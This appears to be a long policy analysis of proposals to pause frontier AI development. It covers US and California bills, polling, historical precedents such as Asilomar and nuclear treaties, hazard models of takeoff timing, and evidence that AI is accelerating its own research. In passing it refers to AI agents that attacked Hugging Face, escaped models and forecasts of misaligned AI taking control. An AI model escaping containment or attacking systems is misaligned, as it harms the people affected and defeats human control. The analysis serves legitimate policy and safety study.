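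Most of the bill's measures would take effect after 18 months. Training compute would grow about elevenfold in that time (5^1.5 ≈ 11) if it kept growing fivefold a year, the trend Epoch AI has measured since 2020. The emergency power would start almost immediately, but Jacobs describes it in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) as a targeted power for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". It would be better suited to dealing with an escaped model than to addressing a general worry about where AI is heading.

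None of the three bills is close to becoming law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that eleven AI bills got through House committees in the summer of 2026, but none had reached a vote of the full House by mid-September. Any bill that Congress has not passed lapses when the new Congress begins on 3 January, and its sponsors must then reintroduce it. Democrats will control that Congress, but most bills need 60 of the 100 senators to reach a final vote, and overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. Until January 2029, a law to slow AI therefore needs either Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override his veto. Only one Republican, Maloy, sponsors any of the three bills.

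The administration can act without Congress, as it did in mid-2026 when it held back OpenAI and Anthropic models. Hashim and colleagues describe the MONITOR Act's licensing as effectively a formal version of what the administration does now. If Trump changed his mind about the danger, he could probably hold back new models within days, but he or a later president could lift an informal restriction just as fast.

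The companies' lobbying matters too. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make blocking a dangerous model legally harder than it is today. Yet Amodei called for a law that would let the government block models in his November essay. This gave lawmakers reason to be confused about what the industry would accept.

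Safety and consumer groups have mostly asked Congress for regulation. In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation and other groups called for binding government standards, mandatory independent audits and no weakening of state laws (ARI, 2026). The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause, also signed. The groups described these requests as a minimum, so some may also want a pause, but they did not make one a condition of their support.

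### Bills for a pause

On 3 September, Senator Bernie Sanders called for an immediate halt to advanced AI development and quoted the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's description of the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Patel replied by asking "Pause to do what?" and said that pausing now would increase the risk of an AI takeover, according to Tech Times UK's *Bernie Sanders Wants to 'Pause AI Development NOW'* (2026).

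Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill on 23 September. As Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, describes it, the bill would:

- permanently ban superintelligence
- pause development of the most advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has set safety rules
- require federal approval before anyone deploys an advanced system
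- punish some violations with up to 20 years in prison

The pause would end when the department finished its rules, whether or not anyone had solved alignment. An administration hostile to the pause could end it early by writing weak rules, while one that supported it could prolong it by delaying them. The definition of superintelligence would also cause disputes. It covers any system that "exceeds human cognitive ability" or could plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment. AI already outperforms people at many intellectual tasks, so someone would have to decide how many more a system must do better than people to meet the definition.

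Employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind have endorsed the bill, but Cappelletti thinks it is unlikely to pass in the current Congress. Sanders says that avoiding the most dangerous AI would ultimately require an agreement with China.

California may vote on a similar measure sooner. On 7 December, state lawmakers introduced a package that includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI and requires emergency shutdown plans, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all headquartered in the state, so the law would cover most American frontier AI developers, though companies might move the research elsewhere.

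Congress could also override it. An earlier federal draft, the Great American AI Act, would have barred states from regulating the development of AI models for three years, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026).

### What the public opposes

Polls have found majority support for a pause in the United States, but the size of the majority varies with the question. In April 2023, YouGov found that 58% to 61% of American adults supported a six-month pause, depending on the wording. That month, Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked about 2,400 adults a more neutral question about pausing the development of large-scale AI systems and found 51% in favour and 25% against.

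Pollsters have more recently asked about other kinds of restraint. In a Future of Life Institute survey of 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025, a combined 64% said either that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is provably safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. The institute campaigns for both a delay and a permanent ban. In a Gallup survey of about 3,100 adults the same year, 80% wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly as a result. Hashim and colleagues report that voters want the next president to back a slowdown, according to a poll published by Transformer in December 2026.

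People who tell pollsters they favour a pause can still vote on other issues. In the Rethink Priorities survey, only 4% thought AI was the most likely cause of human extinction. Answers to a simple question about a pause also don't show whether people would still want one if China didn't pause, which is the choice Trump presents.

Opposition to data centres has had more effect at the ballot box. On 3 November 2026, local voters in ten states decided 41 measures on data centres, by CNBC's count, and sided against the industry in nearly all of them. The news site Capital B reported that opponents were worried about electricity bills, water use and air pollution. Cappelletti cites a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC in which 53% of Americans were extremely or very concerned about AI's environmental impact, up from 41% a year earlier.

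Stopping frontier training would do little for these voters, because data centres that switched to serving customers would need about as much electricity and water as before. A county that turns away a data centre also doesn't stop the company from training its model elsewhere. The votes were held where opponents had organised well enough to get a measure on the ballot, so they aren't a representative sample of the country.

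Politicians could still combine opposition to data centres with support for a pause. People who dislike a nearby data centre may be glad to support a pause, and the results show that many voters will turn down investment from the world's richest companies.

Public pressure has closed a large industry before. After the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident in Japan, Germany quickly shut eight of its 17 reactors, and it closed the last three in 2023. Nuclear power had supplied more than a fifth of the country's electricity. But Germany could replace that electricity from other sources, and closing the reactors did not give a rival a military advantage.

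### China, Britain and the United Nations

China's government reacted angrily to Amodei's September essay, in which he said that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger to the world. TechRadar's headline described the response as an accusation of a "Cold War tactic". Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, said that fearmongering and confrontation "will only disrupt the process of global AI governance". Guo was objecting to an American plan to stay ahead of China, so his statement leaves open whether China would accept limits that apply equally to both countries.

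In July 2025, Chinese Premier Li Qiang called for a World AI Cooperation Organization, in which countries would coordinate rules and share the technology. Joining such a body would not by itself oblige China to limit its training runs.

The United States and China have agreed on one narrow limit. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. They set up no inspections, and neither country had to give up a system it was known to want. Cappelletti expected AI safety to be a central subject of the talks when Xi visited the White House in September 2026.

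A US-China hotline for AI incidents would commit the two governments to even less. Either could use it to warn the other that a model had escaped, or to explain that an attack by AI agents was an accident, before the other retaliated. Neither would have to stop training, and each would still decide what to report. But a hotline can be a first step toward limits. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set one up in June 1963, less than two months before they signed their first treaty limiting nuclear tests.

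On 30 November 2026, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on all nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. His office said Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China, to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. G20 declarations are not legally binding. Britain does not yet plan to bind its own developers either, since Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law.

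A week earlier, UN Secretary-General António Guterres had called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight. He cannot compel them to. The Security Council can impose legal obligations on all UN members, but the United States and China can each veto its resolutions. A treaty would bind only the countries that ratified it.

Neither proposal is a halt, and Burnham and Guterres are working against a recent trend. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes how international meetings on AI shifted their focus from safety to sovereignty, investment and adoption. But if governments did accept disclosure and independent checks, they would have some of the arrangements they needed to agree to a halt later.

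### Earlier halts

Scientists and governments have stopped or limited dangerous technologies several times, for very different reasons. Sanders compares an AI agreement to the nuclear treaties between Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev. One expert cited in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thinks slowing the AI race could be even harder than negotiating the Cold War arms treaties.

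| Halt or limit | Who stopped | How long | How others checked | What they gave up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Molecular biologists, voluntarily | About 7 months | No formal checks | Two kinds of experiment |
| Gain-of-function funding, 2014–17 | US government funders | 3 years and 2 months | Agencies reviewed grants | About 20 projects, some later exempted |
| Nuclear test moratorium, 1958–61 | United States, Soviet Union, Britain | Nearly 3 years | No agreed inspections | All test explosions |
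| Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | The same three, then most countries | No end date | Each country's own monitoring | Tests in the air, in space and under water |
| SALT I missile freeze, 1972 | United States and Soviet Union | 5 years | Spy satellites | Additional missile launchers |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | United States and Soviet Union | 31 years | Inspectors at missile sites | All ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km |
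| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Eventually every country | No end date | National reports and air samples | Chemicals that destroy the ozone layer |

#### Scientists and their funders

In July 1974, the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists not to do certain experiments that joined DNA from different organisms. They feared that bacteria carrying new genes for drug resistance, or genes from tumour viruses, might escape and infect people. Researchers appear to have complied. In February 1975, about 150 people met at Asilomar in California and replaced the moratorium with safety rules that were stricter for more dangerous experiments. Riskier work required sealed laboratories or weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory.

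The 2026 statement by AI company employees resembles Berg's letter, but Berg's group did the experiments themselves and could stop. The AI employees work for companies that decide what to train, and they asked the government to develop tools for slowing down later. The biologists also had no billion-dollar products to protect, since the first well-known company in the field, Genentech, was not founded until 1976. They ended their moratorium quickly because they knew how to contain bacteria, but nobody has an equally dependable way to contain a superintelligence.

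In October 2014, the US government stopped funding new experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or easier for mammals to catch through the air. It also asked researchers with existing grants to pause voluntarily. It acted after a series of laboratory accidents that summer, including one in which dozens of staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention may have been exposed to live anthrax. In December 2017, the government replaced the funding pause with case-by-case reviews.

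The pause is a good precedent for a government responding to accidents before anyone had died in an epidemic. But the government could stop those experiments just by withholding grants, whereas officials would have to forbid frontier AI work that investors and customers are eager to fund. The pause also did not cover research funded privately or by other countries. Even among its own projects, the government had to exempt some that were useful for studying disease, and regulators would face a similar problem in deciding which AI research counts as safety work.

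#### Replacing an industry's products

The Montreal Protocol is the most successful of these agreements, and it regulated an existing industry. It first aimed to halve the use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators and spray cans, by the end of the 1990s. Governments signed before scientists had fully established that CFCs caused the ozone hole over Antarctica, then tightened the limits as the evidence grew. Members restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and rich members paid poorer ones to switch to other chemicals. Under Plan S, members would copy the trade restrictions by refusing to sell chips to non-members.

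Chemical companies lost much less from the CFC phase-out than AI companies would from a halt. DuPont, the largest producer, earned about 2% of its revenue from CFCs and hoped to sell the replacements. A frontier AI company has no safer substitute worth as much as a better model. No government expected CFCs to bring it military power, either.

Cheating on CFCs was also easier to detect than a secret training run would be, because CFCs from a secret factory end up in air that anyone can sample, while a training run leaves no comparable trace. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the discovery.

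#### Nuclear rivals

Nuclear weapons involve the same kind of rivalry as AI, and the first attempt to restrain them broke down within three years. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in late 1958 without signing a treaty. The United States declared itself free to resume at the end of 1959, and France, which had not joined, tested its first bomb in 1960. The Soviet Union was the first of the three to resume, in September 1961, and carried out more than 50 tests in just over two months. It had evidently prepared during the moratorium, as a country might use an AI pause to stockpile chips and plan its next training run.

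The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty in August 1963, less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis had brought them close to nuclear war. They left out underground tests because they could not agree on inspections. The United States wanted at least seven a year, and the Soviet Union would allow no more than three. This exemption let the United States carry out more tests after the treaty than before it, all of them underground. Similarly, if governments ban only the large AI training runs they know how to detect, companies could continue advancing AI by improving algorithms instead.

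The missile freeze of 1972 had a similar loophole. It limited launchers but not the number of warheads on each missile, so both countries fitted missiles with several warheads and their arsenals kept growing. A fixed limit on training compute would have the same weakness, because better algorithms would produce more capability from each operation.

Reagan and Gorbachev's 1987 treaty is more encouraging. The two countries destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles, and for 13 years American inspectors were stationed outside a Soviet missile factory while Soviet inspectors watched one in Utah. This shows that rivals can accept the kind of intrusion an early AI halt would need. But each country kept thousands of other nuclear weapons and could still deter an attack. An AI halt would restrict the most capable systems either country had, which are also used to earn money and do research.

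The superpowers signed these treaties because they feared each other's weapons. Fear of a rival's AI could lead the United States and China to negotiate, but it also gives them a reason to race. The country in the lead would have a stronger motive to stop if it feared losing control of its own AI. Nuclear arms control is a poor guide to that fear, since a bomb has no goals and cannot copy itself to another computer. Berg's group, by contrast, feared what its own experiments might release and stopped before anyone had been hurt.

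## Does a delay lower the risk or only postpone it?

The biologists who stopped their gene-splicing experiments in 1974 used the delay to make the work safer. If they had only waited, the experiments would have been just as dangerous when they resumed. An AI pause could lower the risk or only postpone it. It gives researchers time to learn how to control more capable models, but people remain exposed to existing models in the meantime, and chips may pile up and allow a burst of progress when the pause ends.

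### An equation for the danger

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, puts the main effects into one equation. It covers the same 18-month period, or takeoff, as Gan's model of a leader and a follower, in which AI goes from automating engineering to surpassing human experts in every field. The catastrophe is an irreversible loss of human control. The hazard is the chance per month that it happens, given that it has not happened yet:

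hazard = [h(F) + k(F) × speed of advance] × e^(−S)

F is the capability of the best model, from 0 at the start of the takeoff to 1 at the end.

- h(F) is the danger of having a model of that capability in use. It builds up with every month people spend at that level.
- k(F) × speed of advance is the danger of moving to stronger models whose properties nobody knows yet. It builds up with every step in capability.
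- S is the stock of safety knowledge, such as methods for aligning and testing models. Each addition of 0.69 to S halves the hazard.

Suppose safety research achieves nothing. A developer that advances at half speed halves the monthly danger from new steps but takes twice as long to complete them, so the same total danger comes later. The danger from existing models doubles because people live with each one for twice as long. Under this assumption, Gan calculates that compute limits that stretched the takeoff from 18 months to 30 would raise the risk of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points.

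In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) make a similar argument about technology in general. They argue that stagnation is not safe once a risky technology exists, and that further progress can bring protective technology sooner and make society rich enough to spend more on safety. They find that the growth rate with the lowest risk is typically above zero and may be high. But the 2024 version of the paper (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) considers speeding up all technology equally, whereas an AI pause would hold back one kind and let work on alignment, vaccines and secure software continue.

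### What a year of safety research might achieve

If the hazard adds up to H over time, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). Gan assumes a 75% risk at full speed, which corresponds to a total hazard of 1.386. The 75% is a judgement by the AI Futures Project, and Gan also cites much lower estimates. In 2022 the forecasting group Samotsvety put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25%, and surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5% to 10%.

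Suppose a developer stops advancing for 12 months at the start of the takeoff, keeps up its usual safety research, and gains no computing power. In Gan's main scenario, S grows by 0.0861 a month, or 1.03 over the year. This multiplies all later hazard by e^(−1.03), or about 0.36, reducing its total from 1.386 to 0.493. An extra year with the existing model adds only 0.018, because the first models of the takeoff are not very dangerous. The new total is 0.511, which means a 40% chance of catastrophe.

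This is an illustration, not evidence that a year's pause would help this much. Gan chose 0.0861 so that the risk would come out at 40%, the AI Futures Project's guess for a strict safety regime. If safety research were half as productive, the same equation would give 57%. If it achieved nothing, the pause would raise the risk slightly, to 76%.

Gan also calculates how productive safety research would have to be for a government to keep two promises at once: to cap monthly risk at about 1.6% for each of three companies, and to delay by no more than 12 months, roughly the time a rival would need to catch up. Without any safety knowledge, the final model would be about 57 times too dangerous to meet the cap, so researchers would have to halve the danger 5.8 times. That would take about 17 months at the assumed productivity, even if every chip were used for safety research. The takeoff and the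 permitted delay together last 30 months, so no policy can keep both promises if research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes.

### Early and late pauses

In Gan's full-speed scenario, models improve slowly for about a year and then very fast. They cover the upper half of the capability range in the last three months, which also contain three-quarters of the danger. Waiting is therefore much riskier later than early on, since just keeping the current model in use carries a risk of about 0.2% a month at the start and 45% a month at the end.

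If chips keep arriving during a pause, the developer spends less time at each of the dangerous levels that follow, because it restarts with more compute. At the growth rate Gan assumes, a developer that pauses for 12 months restarts with four times as much compute and does research twice as fast.

To isolate this effect, Gan assumes that safety research achieves nothing. A 12-month pause at the start then adds 0.028 to the total hazard during the pause and removes 0.201 afterwards, which lowers the risk from 75% to about 70%. The later reduction depends little on when the pause begins, but the hazard added during the pause rises with the capability of the model people already have. The two are equal for a 12-month pause that starts in month 12.8 of the 18-month takeoff, and one that starts later raises the risk.

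A lower baseline risk would not change the break-even month, because it would shrink the pause's harms and benefits in the same proportion. The early pause would reduce risk by less, though, by only about 1.2 percentage points at a baseline of 10%.

If safety research works as well as Gan assumes, pausing stays worthwhile for longer. If we leave out the growth in compute, each extra month of pausing lowers the risk until month 15.9.

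A late pause looks so bad partly because Gan assumes that the newest model stays in use. A developer with a very dangerous model could instead switch it off and go back to an older one. It would lose revenue and the chance to study the model while it runs, but it would avoid most of the danger of waiting.

Amodei argues that better models make safety research more productive, which is a reason to pause later. Gan also tests this, for a 12-month pause that moves research compute to safety. If research becomes three times as productive over the takeoff and everything researchers learn still applies to the strongest models, pausing at once remains best. If half of that knowledge also becomes useless during the takeoff, the best time to start the pause is month 9.2, but waiting until then only reduces the risk to 27%, compared with 30% for pausing at once.

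### When a compute overhang becomes dangerous

The fast progress that lowers the risk in Gan's model is exactly what people fear from a compute overhang. Gan's equations show how much faster the takeoff would be if a pause at the start gave way to unrestrained development:

| Length of pause | Compute at restart | Length of takeoff after restart |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1× | 18 months |
| 1 year | 4× | 11.2 months |
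| 2 years | 16× | 6.5 months |
| 3 years | 64× | 3.6 months |
| 5 years | 1,024× | 1 month |

The scenario in the last row is unlikely, since investors would have little reason to buy a thousand times as much compute to serve customers with old models. But even a two-year delay would leave people about a third of the original time to notice problems and react.

Whether this is more dangerous depends on how much the monthly risk rises with speed. In Gan's equation, a developer that advances twice as fast runs twice the monthly risk from new steps for half as long, so the total risk from those steps doesn't change. If the monthly risk rose with the square of the speed, the developer would run four times the monthly risk for half as long, and the total would double. Gan acknowledges that an early pause could backfire in that case.

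A test that takes a month is of little use if a better model arrives every week, and legislators cannot work 18 times as fast to keep up with developers. An overhang is therefore most dangerous when chip production has continued through a long pause, the pause ends all at once, and safety methods still depend on slow human checks.

Governments could prevent the overhang by limiting chip production during the pause, or they could limit research when it ends. In Gan's scenario, a developer that has waited a year can repeat its original path at the original speed with an eighth of its compute instead of half. Gan calls this "learn-then-replay". In the strictest version, the developer spends the first year entirely on safety research, then also uses all the compute it doesn't need for the replay on safety. The risk of catastrophe falls to 2%, but customers get no service for 30 months, which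 no company would accept voluntarily. In a less strict version, customers get no service for 7.5 months and the risk is 8%.

By contrast, if investment collapsed in the AI winter that wolajacy fears, few new chips would pile up. Algorithms could still improve, since developing them takes much less money.

### Bostrom's case for a short, late pause

The philosopher Nick Bostrom did much to make extinction from AI a subject of serious study, but he now argues that long delays are usually a mistake for people alive today. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence that did what people wanted might cure most of what kills them.

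In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left to live. If superintelligence gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. Launching it at once would raise life expectancy unless the chance of killing everyone exceeded 97% (1 − 40/1,400). That threshold depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence gave people only 20 extra years, the threshold would be 33%.

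People don't have to choose between now and never, so Bostrom also calculates how long they should wait if research makes a launch safer each year. The best delay in years is:

(1/r) × ln[p × (m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

Here p is the risk of launching today and r is the rate at which research reduces it. The yearly death rates before and after a successful launch are m₀ = 1/40 and m₁ = 1/1,400. When the formula gives zero or less, people should launch immediately. It produces these delays:

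| Risk if launched today | Risk falls 1% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | None | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | None | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |

Under the formula, the longest delays occur when research reduces risk at a moderate rate, because waiting gains almost nothing if research makes little progress, and a short wait is enough if it makes a lot. The formula favors launching even when the risk is still high. If risk falls by 10% a year, the best time to launch is when the chance of killing everyone has dropped to about 19%.

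Bostrom then allows the pace of safety research to vary. He expects a "safety windfall" once developers have the finished system, because they can test it directly and use it in the research. He expects the easy discoveries to run out after a year or so. In many of his scenarios, the best policy is what he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means building the system quickly and then pausing for a few months or years before full deployment.

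Bostrom and Gan reach nearly opposite conclusions about timing, mainly because they disagree about when an AI system becomes dangerous. Bostrom assumes that the catastrophe can happen only at launch, so a finished system waiting in a laboratory is fairly safe, whereas Gan treats a system as dangerous as soon as it is running. The attack on Hugging Face supports Gan on this point, since OpenAI had not released the models that carried it out. Bostrom's late pause would need much better containment than OpenAI had in July.

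### Whose interests count

Bostrom considers only people who are already alive, and says so in the subtitle. Häggström (2026) objects in *Full speed ahead!* that this leaves out the future generations whom Bostrom's earlier work emphasised. Many living people care about what happens after their deaths, and Häggström doubts that most would accept even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse for the chance to live to 1,000. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone builds superintelligence, and criticises Bostrom for not mentioning consent.

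Commenters on the forum LessWrong raised other objections to *Optimal timing for superintelligence*. One argued that Bostrom had ignored fates worse than death, such as permanent servitude to whoever controlled the AI. Others wanted him to give more weight to medical research that could lengthen lives without superintelligence.

Bostrom replied that he doesn't necessarily endorse counting only existing people, but that this view may be part of a more plausible one, so its implications are worth knowing. He agreed that progress in longevity medicine would justify a longer wait.

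Bostrom's paper is most useful for correcting the assumption that delay does no harm. It can't establish how much risk humanity should take, because the answer depends mostly on whose lives one chooses to count. Bostrom writes that the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

### Fourteen ways to backfire

Bostrom also lists 14 ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm beyond delaying the benefits. Seven could follow from a pause that came too early or that governments designed or enforced badly:

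- People decide that an early pause was pointless and refuse a later one.
- Companies fill in forms instead of reducing risk.
- Development moves to less careful companies or countries.
- An exemption for national security moves it into the military.
- Countries cheat on an agreement, or come into conflict over accusations of cheating.
- Chips and algorithms keep improving, creating an overhang.
- A temporary pause turns into a permanent ban.

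Three harms could occur even if a pause worked as planned. The economy could fall into recession, making people more hostile to one another. Existing AI and other dangers could do harm that more advanced AI would have prevented. Governments could use the means of enforcing the pause to become more totalitarian.

The other four come from campaigning. If no disaster follows, people may stop listening to those who warned of one. Talk of a pause may convince governments that AI is a strategic prize and intensify the race. Some campaigners may turn violent, and AI companies may respond to the pressure by sidelining safety researchers.

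Most of the objections in the first group are reasons to design a pause carefully. They would count against pausing altogether only if governments could not design a pause that handles these problems better, which is a real possibility for cheating and relocation. The fear of a permanent ban is a weaker objection, as Grace argues.

Bostrom gives no probabilities for the harms on his list, so its length is little guide to how likely a pause is to do more harm than good. Racing could also cause various harms. He finds it relatively attractive for a leading developer to use up its lead by pausing, because this needs no new enforcement system and the pause ends when a competitor catches up. But he notes that such leads last only a few months.

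### "Pause to do what?"

Patel's question to Sanders has several possible answers, and in Gan's model the choice makes a large difference. The table shows the value of a month's pause, ignoring any growth in compute:

| Use of compute during the pause | Speed of safety learning | Fall in total hazard from a month's pause at the start | Last month when pausing helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| All for customers | Half the usual | 0.057 | 14.8 |
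| Usual 5% for safety | Usual | 0.117 | 15.9 |
| Research compute moved to safety | 2.16 times the usual | 0.255 | 16.7 |

An early month of a pause is more than four times as valuable when the chips move to safety research as when they all go to customers. Companies would prefer to serve customers, because they pay. A law that stopped frontier training without specifying what should replace it would therefore probably lead to the least useful kind of pause, with the chips going to customers.

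Safety researchers would still need something useful to do with the chips. According to Patel, Christiano thinks no single current approach has a better than even chance of letting people control superintelligence, and hopes AI systems will find the solution during the intelligence explosion. That weakens the case for a pause devoted only to alignment, because a halt might stop progress before any model was good enough to find the solution. But it fits Christiano's proposal to pause until companies can protect their secrets, since a secure lead would let them go slowly once their models could help with alignment. Mowshowitz writes that Christiano also thinks racing ahead at full speed has a 50% chance of ending in disaster.

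Lifland would use a pause to negotiate with China, which doesn't require a scientific discovery. The pause would reduce the risk only if it led to an agreement or persuaded China to slow down. Developers can also pause to fix a problem they already know how to fix, as OpenAI did in September.

Researchers could also use the pause to measure how dangerous their models are, one of the three abilities Carlsmith thinks safe development requires. Gan's results suggest measuring how much a month of safety research reduces the danger and how well its lessons carry over to stronger models. Governments could then use these measurements to judge whether to extend the pause, which they would otherwise have to guess.

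### Pausing now or waiting

Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, discussed when to pause in a November podcast (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). Kokotajlo thinks there is a more than 50% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil puts the chance at around 20%, and his median date for full automation is 2040.

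Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree mainly about whether AI can speed up its own development without much more hardware. If it can, better models would find more efficient algorithms, which would produce still better models on the same chips, and developers could make perhaps ten years of progress in six months. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to call this likely in the next three years. Kokotajlo puts the chance that companies fully automate AI research in 2027 at slightly over half, and thinks progress will then probably accelerate a lot. Unless something slows the companies substantially, Kokotajlo expects misaligned AI to be in control within a couple of years.

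Erdil thinks it is too early to pause. Patel chose the line "If we pause now, people still won't understand what's at stake" as the episode's subtitle. If the public and governments didn't understand the danger, they might give up on a pause before it achieved anything and be less willing to try again. That outcome is the first item on Bostrom's list.

Suppose the world will tolerate only one pause and must choose between pausing now and waiting until 2029. The better choice depends heavily on the odds of an explosion before then. Pausing now wastes the opportunity if there would have been no explosion by 2029, and waiting misses it if there is one. At Erdil's 20%, pausing now is better if missing the opportunity would be more than four times as bad as wasting it (0.8/0.2). At 50%, pausing now is better if missing the opportunity would be even slightly worse than wasting it.

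Anyone who thinks an explosion would probably end human control should therefore want to pause now, even at Erdil's odds, if the pause would work. The case for waiting needs another reason, such as doubt that a pause would work yet or confidence that advanced AI would treat people well. Kokotajlo and Erdil also disagree about how well AI would treat people and how reassuring it is that today's models mostly seem nice.

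Governments might avoid the choice by agreeing now on a warning sign that would start a pause later. They would have to act quickly, because in Gan's scenario capability is still below the halfway point in month 15 and the takeoff is over three months later. Stopping too early would lose a few months of progress and perhaps some public patience, but stopping too late could mean that people spend the pause with a model they can't control.

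Kokotajlo and Erdil give different odds, but they agree that the world needs a plan and that the United States should stop antagonising China if superintelligence may require a global treaty.

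## Can preparedness keep up with capability?

People will need defences against existing and future AI models whatever governments decide about a pause. Security teams, hospitals and legislators work at about the same speed from year to year. They will fall behind if AI improves faster than they can respond, or if dangerous abilities become cheap to use before anyone has prepared for them.

### Whether AI is advancing faster

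Anthropic and Epoch AI disagree about whether progress has recently sped up. On Epoch AI's combined benchmark score, the best public models have improved by a steady 14 points a year since September 2024. Anthropic's own version of the score includes models it has not released, and on that version its rate of progress has roughly doubled.

The best evidence for a doubling comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A METR team spent 11 weeks studying internal data on Anthropic's models, computing and staff, and interviewed about 15 employees, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). The team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speedup. The estimated speedup ranged from 1.1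 to 2.9 times, depending on how the team analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when the team included other companies' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors, so outsiders can't check it.

Epoch AI's public data are compatible with either view. In the scores behind its trend, the record rose from 136.6 in September 2024 to 150.3 in October 2025, or about 12.8 points a year. It then rose to 162.5 by June 2026, or about 18.2 points a year. That is 1.4 times as fast, which matches METR's figure for several companies together. But each score could be off by up to about four points, so chance could explain the whole difference. Claude Fable 5.2's score of 174 in November added another 11.5 points in about five months, nearly twice the usual rate. However, Epoch had changed how it calculated the score by then, so part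 of that jump may not be real.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks public scores are misleading. Including Anthropic's unreleased models raises the estimated speed-up to about 1.9 times, while the released models alone could suggest that progress jumped once, when Anthropic built Mythos, and then continued at its old rate. If Mowshowitz is right, defenders who watch only public models will learn of an acceleration months late.

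The pseudonymous nostalgebraist gives a less alarming explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024). OpenAI's pace of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it began training models to reason at length, and Anthropic's doubled only in late 2025. If AI agents had caused a second doubling, the frontier should now be moving four times as fast as in early 2024, but each company has sped up only once. Anthropic may have gained the benefits of reasoning a year later than OpenAI. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) also found that reasoning models had driven acceleration on three of the four measures it examined.

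METR tentatively thinks that other causes probably mattered more in late 2025, but that AI assistance accounts for most of the extra speed now. The next year should help settle the question. If Anthropic sped up only because it benefited late from reasoning, it should keep improving steadily at its new pace, but if AI is speeding up its own development, the pace should rise again.

Ajeya Cotra of METR, who did not work on the assessment or see the redacted evidence, expects the pace to rise. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) points out that doubling the overall rate of progress takes much more than twice the research labour. Suppose half of a company's progress normally comes from better methods and half from more training compute. If compute grows as before, methods must improve three times as fast to double the total (0.5 × 3 + 0.5 = 2). Researchers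 also need chips to test their ideas, so Cotra assumes that tripling the speed of discovery takes about nine times as much labour.

Cotra estimates, allowing for uncertainty, that AI must have multiplied researchers' labour by a factor of four to nine when the speed-up began. The factor may be about ten today, because researchers make the easy discoveries first and the remaining ones take more work. Anthropic's staff informally report a factor of about 12. Cotra writes that if better models keep raising this factor, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

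But the benchmarks mostly contain tasks with clear answers, and research involves many other kinds of work. In October, Epoch AI said AI could not yet automate AI R&D. In November, it tested six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of employees, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

Preparation is difficult even if AI progress has not sped up. Operation Patchlight, the Institute for Progress's proposal for repairing open-source software, would take three years. At Epoch's steady rate, AI would gain 42 points in that time, almost the gap between GPT-4 and Fable 5.2. At twice that rate, AI would gain as much by the programme's halfway point.

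### How fast a dangerous ability becomes cheap

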